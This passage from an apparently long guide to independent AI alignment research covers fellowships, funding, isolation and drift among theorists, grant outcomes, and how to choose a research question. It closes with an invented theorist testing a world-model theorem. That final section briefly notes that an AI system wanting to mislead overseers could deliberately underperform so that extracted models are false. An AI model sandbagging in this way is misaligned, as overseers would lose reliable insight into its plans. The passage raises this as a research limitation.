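The fellows spent most of the three months learning the background, as had happened at AI Safety Camp. The fellowship had gone well, so Altair extended it by four months to give the same people a better chance of getting results. Each fellow's 240 hours amount to six full-time weeks, which matches Dovetail's later estimate of how long newcomers need to get up to speed. The time needed to learn the background may explain part of Hobbhahn's sketch. An average LTFF grant covered about five months at the fund's typical stipend, so a newcomer to agent foundations would have spent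 more than a quarter of that time catching up, and probably more without anyone to ask.

Altair let all the fellows choose the project that interested them most, and they chose four different ones. As a result, they collaborated less and he found it harder to follow their work. He now wishes he had put some of them on the same project, because he thinks they would have been equally happy with it. He also wishes he had asked each fellow to present their project to the others after a few weeks, because the weekly meetings were too short for them to follow each other's work.

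Dovetail made its next round more structured after winning a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative research. *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* (Dovetail, 2025) offered places to roughly four to six people for ten weeks, with extensions to a year for some. The fellowship paid at a rate of £36,000 a year, or about £6,900 for ten full-time weeks. Fellows would meet two to five times a week and had to produce a write-up at the end. Applicants who reached the later stages received £200 to spend six to ten hours on a project proposal, whether or not they were accepted.

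One of the suggested projects started from a theorem by Richens and colleagues. They proved that a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that can achieve every goal in a certain set must contain enough information to reconstruct its whole environment. According to Dovetail's schedule of closing talks, the fellow Santiago Cifuentes was due to present an extension of this theorem in January 2026. It covers agents that may act differently in the same situation and can observe only part of their surroundings. A new theorem within a few months is encouraging, although he might have proved it working alone.

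In 2026, Dovetail advertised another ten-week fellowship, this time open only to UK residents because of the funding, with extensions only if money allowed. The fellowship required strong mathematical research ability but no experience in AI safety, according to a notice in the Oxford Mathematical Institute's bulletin (Oxford Mathematical Institute, 2026). So a group can recruit well beyond the usual forums, but Dovetail still depends on grants, and its members are not much more secure than someone working alone.

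### Iliad and other ways to find colleagues

Iliad, which runs the conference that Wentworth praised in 2024, now also runs training and research programmes in the mathematics of alignment. *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship* describes a taught course of about a month, followed by three months of mentored research for some participants. The course includes agent foundations, learning theory and debate. Iliad looks for the sort of people who might do a doctorate in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, but it doesn't require one. It has published the curriculum, which is useful to anyone who can't attend.

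According to *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* (2026), Iliad's most recent fellowship ran in London from 7 September to 4 December, with $6,000 a month for travel and housing. Autumn courses took place in London and Berkeley, each with a $5,000 allowance. All have finished, so applicants can look for Iliad's 2027 dates.

These programmes grew out of a six-week residency that Iliad ran with PIBBSS, an organization that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. PIBBSS (2025) said it aimed for participants to win philanthropic funding afterwards, either to start new research groups or to support other projects. This is close to what Gleave wanted from a bridge, except that the residency may lead to a group that doesn't exist yet.

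A conference takes much less time. Iliad announced a 2026 conference for 150 to 200 people in Berkeley from 3 to 7 August. Tickets were free, participants could propose and lead sessions, and Iliad offered some help with travel and accommodation to those who needed it. An independent theorist could therefore present unfinished work without university travel funding, and perhaps meet a future collaborator.

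Researchers can also join an institution mainly on paper. In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 session, Gavin Taylor described virtual research institutes such as the Ronin Institute and IGDORE, where he was a board member. These institutes let unaffiliated researchers apply to academic funders, manage the grants for a smaller fee than a university usually charges, and can act as a formal employer. Byrnes calculated that he would be financially worse off as an employee in the United States, though he accepted that joining an institution would save trouble. An affiliation might also help with funders that prefer to pay institutions, as the UK's Alignment Project may. Taylor's account is six years old, so applicants should check what each institute still offers. An affiliation alone also doesn't provide a colleague to read a proof.

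### Evidence that could settle the dispute

None of this evidence compares similar people with and without a group. Programmes pick the applicants they think are strongest, so their members might do better afterwards even if the programme made no difference. A programme with more good applicants than places could avoid this problem by drawing lots among the borderline applicants. Everyone in the draw would receive the same stipend, but only the winners would get a mentor and weekly meetings. Two years later, specialists could judge everyone's written work without knowing who had been in the group, and the organizers could check who was still in the field.

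If 30% of those working alone produced something the specialists found useful, compared with 50% of those in a group, such a trial would need about 90 people on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Dovetail takes roughly four to six people at a time, so several programmes would have to pool their applicants over several years.

Even then, the two camps might interpret the result differently. Gleave and Hobbhahn care mainly about how a typical independent researcher does, which the trial would measure. Wentworth wants somebody to find a better frame, which might happen once in several hundred attempts, or never. Putting a group's members on shared projects, as Altair now thinks he should have done, may help most of them but make an unexpected idea less likely. A trial with 180 people would be too small to detect that loss.

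## Reports of isolation and drift, and what became of funded projects

Nobody has run a trial to test whether working alone causes the problems that Hobbhahn and the funders described. The direct evidence is funders' impressions, personal accounts, and one informal check on the results of early grants. Research on inventors and doctoral students provides some indirect evidence.

### What funders expected to go wrong

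Daniel Eth, a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, described the risks of long-term independent research in the fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report. He was explaining a grant of $80,401 to Tegan McCaslin, who studied the future of AI partly by comparing it with biological evolution. The fund had already paid for her independent work twice. Eth thought the largest danger was that research could become detached from the concerns of its field and so have almost no value. He also worried about a lack of feedback on particular projects and on the researcher's skills. He thought independent work gets less attention than equally good work from an organization, whose contacts naturally share it.

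Eth saw no sign that McCaslin's research had become detached, though he thought too few people knew about it. He listed the dangers partly to help other independent researchers and gave no examples of people who had been harmed by them.

In the same report, Adam Gleave explained a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi for a year of independent alignment research. Gleave had doubts about researchers working alone, so he set a fairly high bar for such grants. He made an exception for Shimi, who had a doctorate in theoretical computer science, talked to Evan Hubinger for about an hour a week, and wanted to join an organization eventually.

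The managers were much less worried about John Wentworth. They gave him $35,000 to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that an AI system will tend to learn the same concepts people use because those concepts reflect real features of the world. Four of the six managers gave this grant the highest possible score. Hubinger argued that researchers who have done good work should have "a sort of tenure", so they can pursue ideas that others don't find exciting. The managers therefore seem to have treated isolation mainly as a risk for people without a strong record.

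### How research drifts

Research drifts when it gradually moves away from its original problem and nobody is in a position to notice. Drift often begins with a sensible step, like those in Hobbhahn's sketch of a shrinking project. For example, a theorist may reduce the shutdown problem to a system with only two decisions, find that too hard, and then assume that the system knows exactly how likely a shutdown is. This version leads to a neat question about a family of functions, and the theorist spends the next few months classifying them. Each question is a reasonable simplification of the one before, but the classification may not help anyone build a machine that accepts being switched off.

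If each simplification independently has an 80% chance of preserving what made the problem important, the chance that the work still matters after five simplifications is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. These figures are invented to illustrate how someone who examines only the latest step can feel safe throughout.

The smaller problem is also more pleasant to work on, because it gives the theorist something to finish. Before Byrnes turned from neuroscience to the alignment problem itself, he found neuroscience much easier and more immediately satisfying, although he thought he could do more good by working on alignment directly. In a university department, a supervisor or seminar visitor may ask how the latest lemma helps with alignment, but an independent researcher can go months without anyone asking.

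Meanwhile the researcher builds up definitions, notation and half-finished proofs, which make it harder to stop. Some of this reluctance is reasonable. If finishing the current result would take one month and getting started on another problem would take three, that is a reason to finish, provided the result is worth having. The months already spent don't make it worth having, but it is easy to mistake them for a reason to finish.

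In *Research update*, Rachum (2025) describes experiments that tried to get AI agents to form groups with each other. Nothing worked, and Rachum had felt for a while that it was time to change direction, but resisted because there was always more to try. The failure was easy to see because the agents either formed groups or didn't, whereas theorists seldom get such a clear sign.

A grant can have the same effect. One software engineer realized during a trial project that research on the inner workings of neural networks didn't suit them, but they had already accepted six months of funding to do it. They eventually made themselves useful by taking over programming tasks from their collaborator, who was better at the research.

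As doubts grow, the researcher may start to avoid talking about the work, because an honest description would invite the question of what it is for. This shuts out the people most likely to notice the problem. As the researcher spends more time on the work, they have more to lose from an honest conversation and avoid it more carefully. This sequence is pieced together from personal accounts, and nobody has measured how common it is.

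### Richard Möhn's four years in Japan

Richard Möhn tried to become an alignment researcher from April 2016 to March 2020 while living in Kagoshima, a city in southern Japan far from any centre of alignment research. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he explains that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had settled on $5,000 a month, from which he had to pay his own social insurance and save for periods without income. When the money ended, the LTFF and one other fund turned him down. AI Safety Camp accepted him for its 2020 camp in Toronto and chose his research proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find the money to support himself for the three months.

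Möhn thought his results had not been good enough to persuade Christiano to continue. He also had too few relationships with people who could have told the funds that he had potential. He had missed the best summer schools and conferences, and for family reasons he didn't want to move. He saw these difficulties as connected, because a researcher needs money to have time for research and for meeting people, but needs results and relationships to get the money.

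He kept revising this diagnosis after he left. Two weeks after publishing it, he wrote that his biggest strategic mistake had probably been to aim for results and a job from the start, when he should have spent two years learning the basics of machine learning. He had only a bachelor's degree in computer science, and by 2020 he had studied those basics three times. That December he decided that starting with projects might have been fine if they had all been in one area, but he had switched areas and started from scratch each time. The following May he added that staying in one area would also have let him keep building relationships with the researchers there.

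His timeline supports this. He experimented with interrupting AI systems as they learned, then began to implement a planning algorithm, hoping to impress an employer. Later he wrote software for two proposals about how AI could help people reason, defined 23 possible research projects, and chose one. He was also applying for jobs, and a single application could take a week.

Doubt also wore him down. He could tell whether his software worked, but research, he said, "always leaves me full of doubt" about its usefulness. He thought more feedback would help, but getting it would again have required time and relationships.

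Isolation was only part of the problem. Möhn lacked training in mathematics and machine learning, and he suspected that he was unsuited to reading papers or working on theory. Someone with the same gaps might have left the field after four years even in London. He had also tried to find company by organizing a remote writing group and keeping a calendar of alignment events. When a reader asked what would have helped, he said he wished he'd had a patient mentor from early 2016, with a weekly video call. In hindsight, he thought such a mentor should have told him to put off projects and job applications and study for a year or two, which a peer in a writing group might not have known to say.

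Most of Möhn's work was programming, so his experience is an imperfect guide to alignment theory. Linda Linsefors guessed that most people in his position would also quit after a few years unless someone created better support for them, but she had only just started interviewing new and aspiring researchers about their difficulties.

### Three months alone and one month in an office

Another researcher worked full-time on a contract for MIRI. Many people at MIRI believed that MIRI's research was very hard but that no other research had any chance of making AI safe. The researcher had come to agree that MIRI's research was very hard, but not that all other research was hopeless. When the contract ended, they set out to settle the matter by reading, thinking, writing and talking to people, because they didn't know what sort of work to do next.

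They knew this could go on forever, so they planned to stop at the end of the month and reassess. When the day came they still had no answer, but they decided they needed only a little more thought and set no new date. They kept going for another two months. Their productivity fell almost to nothing, they dreaded sitting down at their desk, and they stopped wanting to talk to people because their lack of progress embarrassed them.

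They got out of it by applying for any training they could find. In January they went to London for ARENA, a course in machine learning engineering, and worked in a shared office with other participants and researchers. They often worked more than ten hours a day and enjoyed it. During breaks they tried to explain their half-formed ideas, and some of these explanations were better than anything they had written alone. By the middle of the month they had an idea for a project. A researcher from another organization spent a weekend helping them build a first version of the experiment, and it worked well enough that they knew what to do next.

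The researcher gives the office much of the credit, but it was not the only change. They had come to London to learn engineering and no longer felt they had to answer the whole question at once. The ideas they explained so successfully may have come partly from the unhappy months before. The project was also an experiment, so they could see results after a weekend. A theorist in the same office would have had the conversations, but probably not the quick results.

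Working with others didn't remove every difficulty. In the spring the researcher led a team of four on a mentored programme and repeatedly avoided questions that might have meant discarding much of the work. They also felt obliged to include everyone's contribution in the final write-up, which made it harder to change direction than if they had been working alone.

### David Matolcsi's 15 months in a research group

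David Matolcsi, a mathematician, had able colleagues throughout his time on the theory team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. ARC's researchers look for formal explanations, which they call heuristic arguments, of why a neural network behaves as it does. Among other uses, they hope these will help estimate how likely a model is to do something so rare that ordinary testing would miss it.

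In *If you don't believe in your work, consider looking for other options*, Matolcsi writes that he was very sceptical of this plan from the start. He told himself that either his colleagues would convince him or he would show that the plan didn't work, freeing a group of talented people to do something else. He still thinks this was fairly reasonable at first, but after six months the arguments had become repetitive. Two months later, visiting friends noticed that he changed the subject whenever they asked about his research. He was afraid they would see "how crazy it was". He believes he should have resigned then, but he stayed for another seven months.

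Matolcsi calls this cowardice. He was bad at programming and considered mathematics his main skill, and the few other places where a mathematician could work on AI safety seemed even less promising. His fears were unfounded. He spent his afternoons reading widely about other areas of AI safety, and when he finally applied for jobs, the European AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute both offered him one. He later wrote that he enjoyed enforcing regulations more than any research he had done.

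Matolcsi wrote that either ARC's research was fundamentally unsound or he still misunderstood some of the basics. One colleague objected that Matolcsi's criticisms concerned "finer details" several layers into a long argument. The colleague took no position on whether the criticisms were fatal, which one could judge only by going through those details.

Matolcsi answered that friends who knew nothing about ARC had come up with the same objections within minutes. For example, he told them that the team wanted to estimate the probability of rare events. When they said this sounded impossible, he explained that the estimate only had to be as good as the model's own knowledge. They asked what that meant, and he couldn't tell them. His senior colleagues always had answers that sounded convincing, but he never properly understood the answers and couldn't reproduce them later. He could not tell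 whether he was failing to follow a sound argument or cleverer people were deceiving themselves.

When a reader asked about a published paper that tested methods for estimating rare outputs, Matolcsi said that the method inspired by ARC's ideas had done worse than the baseline, but that the experiments were early and inconclusive. Other people at ARC rated its chances more highly than he did, and he accepts that those who worked on narrower questions could reasonably leave the larger ones to others.

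ARC's research had kept to its goal, so this was not quite drift. Matolcsi doubted the approach from the start, but like the former MIRI contractor, he put off a decision and became too ashamed to discuss his work. This happened even though he had the company and criticism that Eth worried independent researchers would lack. He describes ARC as a very good workplace with kind colleagues who listened to his doubts, so poor management doesn't explain what happened. He got plenty of feedback, but neither he nor his colleagues had a test that could settle their disagreement. Theorists working alone have the same problem, because the whole field lacks such tests.

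A good institution may even make it easier to stay too long. Matolcsi had a job he otherwise enjoyed and colleagues whose judgement he respected. Nothing forced him to decide in the way that rejections from two funders forced Möhn to reconsider his future. On this evidence, joining a group can relieve loneliness and bring more criticism, but it doesn't reliably stop people from continuing work they no longer believe in. The evidence is thin, since it comes from three people who chose to write about a bad period, and people who are happily employed or independent have less reason to write.

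Colleagues are also unlikely to notice drift if they have all drifted together. *The Field of AI Alignment* compares the whole field to a drunk who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. *What just happened?* complains that alignment researchers no longer share any definition under which "alignment research" is robustly good for the world. Anyone who accepts either criticism should want some critics from outside the field. The friends who made Matolcsi so uncomfortable asked useful questions partly because they had no background in ARC's research.

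One of Matolcsi's readers pointed to a large experiment by the economist Steven Levitt, in which people struggling with a decision tossed a coin. Those whose coin landed on "change" were more likely to make the change, and six months later they were happier than those whose coin landed on "no change". Another reader objected that almost the whole effect came from people who had left a job or ended a relationship, and that self-reported happiness is open to bias. Leaving a job is the relevant case here, but Levitt measured happiness, and a person can become happier by leaving research that was about to succeed.

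### More recent accounts by theorists

Theorists' accounts from the past year are less bleak. One theorist, who had a grant through Manifund, reported early in 2026 that they had spent the previous year finally writing about many ideas they had long meant to explain. They considered this a big success, though it had exhausted them. Someone had already offered to try experiments based on some of the ideas. The theorist was independent but hardly isolated, since they were also running a project at AI Safety Camp and preparing to mentor at MATS.

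Byrnes found 2025 slow going, and kept up his spirits by listing things he had learned, or thought he had learned, that year. By December the list was quite long. He had not solved the problem, but he could see that his understanding had changed. Such a list doesn't prove that the new knowledge is useful, and a researcher who has drifted could also write a long one.

Earlier comments by independent researchers are more mixed. One had spent nine months learning and a few more working alone, and had narrowly missed getting a job in London. They thought independence was a great way to build some skills, but their ideas developed so slowly that they couldn't tell whether to persist or try something else. Another said short funding was a problem, but working alone was the biggest one. This person looked for collaborators to stay motivated. They also had no institution to help with promotion, proofreading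 and graphics, which probably reduced the effect of their work.

### What became of 23 early grants

Personal accounts can show how a project goes wrong, but not how often this happens. Nuño Sempere made a rough attempt to find out in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. He looked at grants the LTFF made in November 2018 and April 2019, so the recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He searched for each recipient on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and compared what he found with what one might have expected from the grant.

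| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less than hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because he might have had a conflict of interest. Of the 17 projects he could judge, 11 (65%) met or exceeded expectations. If the six he couldn't judge are included, the success rate is 48% if they all failed and 74% if they all succeeded. Measured by money, the range is 41% to 76%. Sempere himself put the success rate at 30% to 40%. He found this disappointing at first, but thought it might be right for a fund that deliberately takes risks.

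Sempere made all these judgements alone, mostly from a quick search. Finding nothing online was also weak evidence that a grant had failed. When he followed up some of these grants, he found that the recipients had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess. This would be a particular problem with theorists, whose work may consist of private notes and failed proofs. He also measured success against expectations, so a project with a low chance of success could do as well as expected without achieving much.

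The grants also varied widely. One of the successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Another grant, of $50,000, helped keep a community centre in Moscow running, which Sempere counted as meeting expectations. Neither result has much to do with whether a person can work out a theory of agency alone. Sempere didn't separate researchers from other recipients, or people working alone from those in groups, so we can't tell from his figures whether working independently caused any of the failures.

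His most useful finding for applicants is that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better. He gives no figures for this, but it fits the fund's confidence in Wentworth. It also suggests doing some of the work unpaid first and applying once there is something to show. Sempere noted that this has drawbacks. The most obvious is that it excludes people who can't afford to work for nothing.

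### Research on lone inventors

Patents give researchers much larger samples. In *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (2010), Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming examined more than half a million patented inventions and measured success by citations from later patents. Earlier work had assumed that whatever makes breakthroughs more likely also makes failures more likely. If working alone did both, it would fit Wentworth's hope that somebody will find a better frame even if most people who try make no progress.

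Singh and Fleming found that people who worked alone were more likely to produce very poor inventions and less likely to produce breakthroughs, especially if they had no organization behind them. Singh and Fleming argued that teams reject more bad ideas and can combine a wider range of knowledge. The variety of team members' experience and the size of their outside networks explained part of the difference. The role of networks is encouraging for independent researchers, who can build one without an employer.

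*Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions* (2021), by Tian Heong Chan, Jürgen Mihm and Manuel Sosa, argues that the advantage of teams depends on whether people can divide an invention into parts and work on them separately. When they can't, lone inventors may do better than teams, provided they have collaborated in the past. Much of agent foundations might be hard to divide in this way. Two people can easily prove separate lemmas, but it is harder for them to split up the search for a good definition of agency. If so, a theorist might do best to spend some years working with others before working alone.

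Patents are a poor proxy for alignment theory, however, because an inventor can often build the device and see whether it works, and patent examiners apply a common standard. Inventors file only when they think they have something worth patenting, so abandoned projects don't appear in the data. Inventors also weren't randomly assigned to work alone. Those without an organization may have had less money or experience, or worked on less promising ideas, and any of these could explain some of their poorer results.

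### Loneliness and doubt among doctoral students

Doctoral students are a closer comparison in some ways, because they spend years on their own uncertain research. Bolotnyy, Basilico and Barreira (2021), in *Graduate Student Mental Health*, surveyed 1,138 students at eight leading American economics departments in autumn 2017, and 513 replied. On standard clinical questionnaires, 24.8% had moderate or severe symptoms of depression or anxiety, more than twice the rate in the general population. The figure was 21.2% among first-year students and 36.7% among those in their sixth year or later.

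These students had supervisors and classmates, and 73% had very good friends in their department. Even so, 16% often felt isolated, compared with 11% of Americans in a separate survey that used a slightly different scale. Only 26% felt that their work was useful always or most of the time, while 70% of their professors and 63% of working-age Americans did. Möhn's constant doubt about the value of his research is therefore common among people with far more support than he had.

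Nearly all the students (96%) had met their main adviser in the previous two months. Their mental health didn't correlate with the number of meetings, but it did correlate with being able to speak honestly in them. About 39% said they could not be honest with their advisers at all about their research progress. Students' reasons for not meeting faculty more often included fear of making a bad impression, doubts about their ideas, and not having done what they had promised at the last meeting. So having a supervisor doesn't prevent the kind of avoidance that Matolcsi describes. Bolotnyy and colleagues thought honesty might be harder because the advisers were also evaluating the students. Independent researchers have the same difficulty with funders who will decide whether to renew their grants.

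More than half the students didn't reply, and those who did may have been unusually unhappy. If all the students who didn't reply were well, the rate of serious symptoms would fall to 11.2%, still about as high as in the general population, or higher. Dishonest or distant relationships with advisers may make students depressed, but depressed students may also withdraw from their advisers and think less of their own work. The American Economic Association's *Graduate school and mental health* (2023) suggests that economists' habit of working alone may make matters worse. The survey can't establish this, and it didn't include independent researchers, who might be lonelier than the students, or happier because they chose their situation and can leave it more easily.

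### Follow-up data that funders could publish

Sempere was surprised that neither the LTFF nor one of its large donors had already done what he did. The fund went on to make hundreds more grants, and recording the same few facts about each would help answer many of the questions he could not answer from his 23. When making a grant, a funder could record the applicant's question and previous experience, whether the work is mainly theoretical, and whether the applicant has regular colleagues. One and two years later, the funder could ask what the person had produced, including unpublished work, and whether they were still in the field.

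It could also ask whether they were still working on the original question and, if not, when and why they had changed. Someone who can name the month and the reason probably decided to change, while someone who can't may have drifted. The answers would give the first rough estimate of how common drift is and whether people with colleagues drift less.

A comparison with rejected applicants would be even more informative. People just above and just below the funding cutoff, like those on the LTFF's list of borderline cases, should be fairly similar. If those who received money were no more likely than those who didn't to be doing useful research two years later, the grants probably made little difference. This comparison would measure the effect of money but not the effect of having company.

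Funders often ask for reports already, but usually for other reasons. One grant in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 report came in two instalments of up to $53,000, and the second depended on satisfactory progress after six months. That condition protects the donor's money, but it also gives the recipient a reason to make the first six months sound better than they were. People would probably answer more honestly if someone with no say over renewals asked the questions. Collecting these reports need not take much effort. The theorist with the Manifund grant wrote their account of 2025 mainly because Manifund reminded them to.

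Privacy is a more serious obstacle. Sempere kept most of his individual assessments private because a bad review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, especially if he was wrong. Funders could avoid much of this harm by publishing only totals. But there are so few independent theorists that even a total might identify someone. Funders would therefore need to combine several years of grants or pool their figures. The reports the Transformative AI Fund has promised so far won't show what became of the people it paid.

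## How to choose a question

Independent theorists have no supervisor to give them a question, and they can recover from only a few bad choices. Möhn, for instance, had to start from scratch each time he changed areas. Most of the written advice comes from Wentworth and Benson-Tilsen, who agree that newcomers should begin with the main obstacles to alignment but disagree about how much to read. Both draw on their own experience. Benson-Tilsen has tried to mentor people in his approach, but he doesn't know how well it worked.

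### The Hamming Questions

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratory, Bell Labs, ate lunch for a while with the chemists there. He asked them what the important problems in their field were, and after about a week he asked which important problems they were working on. Some time later he asked why they were doing their work at Bell Labs if it wasn't important and wouldn't lead to anything important, and after that he had to eat with other people.

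In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth recommends that newcomers ask themselves two questions: what are the most important problems in your field, and how are you going to solve them? He thinks their most common mistake is not knowing what the main obstacles are or how their project would help with one. A theorist working on the shutdown problem could answer the second question by explaining why the known scoring rules fail and what the theorist would try that might avoid the same failure, rather than just saying that the problem is important.

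Wentworth also warns that justifying a choice of question afterwards can't improve the choice. Someone who loves category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, can always write a paragraph linking it to AI, but that paragraph is worth little if they had already decided to do category theory. He suggests setting aside any favourite idea and starting again from the problem.

Wentworth thinks clear answers to the Hamming Questions are almost enough to get a grant, but not necessary. Habryka had given him a rough account of what successful applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund usually had. Some wrote an application that showed they understood the problem and had a real strategy, though this was rare. Others had a reference from someone the fund's managers trusted, or had already shown their understanding in public writing. Byrnes, who got funding despite his modest first aims, told Wentworth's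 readers not to be put off if they would never announce a major contribution. He added that people just starting to dabble won't have a good picture of the field yet. The Hamming Questions are therefore most useful to someone who is about to ask for money.

### What makes a project plausible

Wentworth and Hubinger both expected to turn down applications for which the assessor could find no plausible view of the problem that would make the work valuable. The assessor doesn't have to share that view. Someone who doubts that future AI systems will maximize a score might still fund work on scoring rules for the shutdown button, because other people have reasonable grounds to think these systems will.

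How much this helps an applicant depends on how much money is available. Suppose an assessor gives the applicant's view a 10% chance of being right, and thinks the project would be worth $1 million if the view is right and nothing if it is wrong. The project's expected value is $100,000, so a $50,000 grant returns $2 for every dollar spent. That is a good grant if the money would otherwise go unspent, but not if competing projects return $3 per dollar. Wentworth was writing in 2021, when the fund complained of having too few good projects. On Lightcone Commons, where evaluators rank projects against each other, one convinced evaluator may help a theorist more than ten who only find the project plausible.

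### Using knowledge that others lack

The theorist Adam Shimi noticed that people who try to do something new usually pick the most obvious direction, which everyone else has tried too. Wentworth advises people to avoid this by using their "Pareto frontier", meaning the combinations of skills in which nobody else beats them on every count. If one theorist in 20 knows advanced probability and one in 50 knows evolutionary biology, and the two are unrelated, only one in 1,000 knows both. Someone who knows both can see something new even if they are fairly ordinary at each.

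Wentworth says other researchers have drawn on category theory and model theory, and he considers evolutionary biology and user interface design rich sources of ideas. If an idea needs only programming, some machine learning and the blogs everyone in the field reads, somebody has probably had it before, though it may still be worth writing up. He thinks an existing strategy looking obviously wrong to a newcomer, for reasons most LessWrong readers would miss, is a very promising sign.

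One reader asked what people without unusual knowledge should study. Fewer alignment researchers know geology than economics, but economics still seems more useful for agent foundations. The reply was that people who work out early how the main alignment strategies might fail, and then study whatever seems useful, will probably end up different enough from everyone else. Those who are studying only machine learning should branch out.

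The advice to use one's unusual knowledge is in tension with the advice to start from the problem, because an expert in an unusual technique will be tempted to look for problems that suit it. One way to reconcile them is to list the important problems first, then use the unusual knowledge to choose among them.

### How much to read

Wentworth expects newcomers to read quite a lot, because they need to know which strategies have failed and to learn enough of the field's jargon to explain their own ideas. Much of the useful material is informal writing about intuitions and broad ideas.

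In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Benson-Tilsen recommends Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing on alignment and suggests "not reading very much more". He argues that the field has failed to solve its problems, state them well, or choose between them, so there is no list of problems to look up. He also wants people to examine their background assumptions early and often, because he sees dangers in deference.

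Instead of more reading, Benson-Tilsen recommends an exercise called Builder/Breaker, in which someone proposes a way to make AI safe and then looks for the fundamental reason it can't work. He advises beginners to do this mostly with complete proposals for safe and useful AGI, because people who work only on components don't learn to spot shell games, in which the hard part is always left to some other component. For example, one theorist designs a scoring rule and assumes someone else will get the system to follow it, while that person assumes the rule will be easy to learn. Benson-Tilsen suggests breaking about five proposals, doing something else for a while, then inventing one or two and breaking those. He thinks people should do five or ten times as much of this as they otherwise would.

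The two agree more than their reading lists suggest. Wentworth also recommends Yudkowsky, and says readers only need to know the disputed pieces well enough to have an informed disagreement. Benson-Tilsen's exercise requires beginners to read other people's proposals and look for flaws in them. But a short list dominated by one author is an odd way to guard against deference, especially when the person recommending it took up decision theory mainly because Yudkowsky worked on it. A newcomer who reads several authors who contradict each other will at least see which assumptions are in dispute.

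Reading too little can lead a researcher to try to be original before knowing what is new. Jozdien did this, and only later thought about the hard part of the problem and settled on a question about translating between an AI system's concepts and a person's.

Hobbhahn thinks it is often best to alternate messily between skimming other people's work and doing one's own. He sees no need to finish every paper or to understand everything on a topic before starting. This seems right for theorists, who often can't tell which parts of a paper matter until they have tried to prove something themselves. But the advice applies to exploring a subject, and anyone about to spend six months on a theorem should first search thoroughly for an existing proof.

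### A test of judgement

The reader who had resigned with three years of savings also asked how to find out quickly whether they were suited to independent research. One commenter answered that newcomers should test their own judgement of what is good and valuable, because independent researchers have to rely on it every day. The commenter suggested that they skim several research agendas, or an overview of the field, and read the first pages of some of the papers mentioned. They should then decide which approach looks most likely to improve alignment, and which one they could contribute to most. Someone to whom all the approaches look the same is probably not suited to the work.

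The test takes only a few days, but it shows whether people have preferences, not whether those preferences are good. An overconfident person will pass easily, while a careful beginner may fail because they can't follow the papers yet. Either would learn more by writing down a reason for each ranking, reading their first and last choices closely, and checking whether the reasons still seem right. Even then, they would have no agreed ranking to compare theirs with, since Wentworth and Hubinger would rank the same applications very differently.

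### Four checks before applying

A researcher with a question in mind can turn this advice into a short procedure. It should take a week or two and produce a few pages to show critics later.

1. Write down each step from the hoped-for result to its use, which researchers call a theory of change. Hobbhahn often realizes early on that a project wouldn't be worth doing even if it succeeded, and drops it.
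2. Search for prior work. This includes everything that cites the paper behind the question, and the passages where other researchers say what they have left open.
3. Find a part of the question that fits into the grant period and would be useful even if the rest never gets done.
4. Name a finding that would show the question to be a bad one.

### An invented theorist and a real theorem

Ruth, an invented theorist, spent six years planning searches for a coastguard, working out how long a crew in poor visibility would take to find a lost boat. She wants a six-month grant, which would be $50,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund's typical rate. Her idea comes from *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind. One of Dovetail's suggested projects started from the paper's theorem, which shows that under certain assumptions an AI agent can't be good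 at a wide range of tasks without having learned how its surroundings work. Someone who sees what the agent does when given various goals can estimate how likely each action is to lead from any state to any other. The agent's choices therefore contain a world model, even if nobody designed it to have one.

The proof uses a kind of bet. For example, a robot might face a door that sticks and opens on 70% of tries. The robot's first move commits it to one of two goals: that the door opens at most k times in 100 tries, or that it opens more than k times. A competent robot will choose "more than" when k is 50 and "at most" when k is 90. It will switch at around 70, so the switching point reveals how often the door opens.

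If the agent can handle goals of up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in the estimate is at most √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))), where P is the true probability. For the door, with n = 101 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), this limit is about 0.065. If the agent is only guaranteed half the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.5), the limit rises to about 0.092. Making the goals four times as long roughly halves the limit.

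The theorem assumes a finite number of states, at least two actions, probabilities that never change, and some route from every state to every other. It also assumes that the agent always sees the true state, acts the same way whenever its history and goal are the same, and is good at goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an agent built only for immediate results may reveal nothing about these probabilities. They did not show that a capable agent uses its world model to plan.

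The paper lists as a limitation that its theorem covers only agents that see their whole environment, which real agents rarely do. Ruth decides to extend the theorem to agents that see only part of it. Her theory of change is that overseers could extract a world model from an AI system they don't understand, use it to predict where the system's plans would lead, and stop the dangerous ones. Richens and colleagues suggest similar uses, and point out that the extracted model gets more accurate as the agent becomes more capable.

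Following Benson-Tilsen's advice, Ruth tries to break the whole proposal. The method gives probabilities only for states that someone has already described. A world described by 300 yes-or-no facts has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The method also assumes the agent does its best at every goal, but a system that wanted to mislead its overseers could choose badly on purpose. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent is not competent at the relevant goals, someone can construct a false model of its environment in which it appears competent. Overseers would need separate evidence that the agent was competent before they could trust the model.

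### What Ruth finds when she checks prior work

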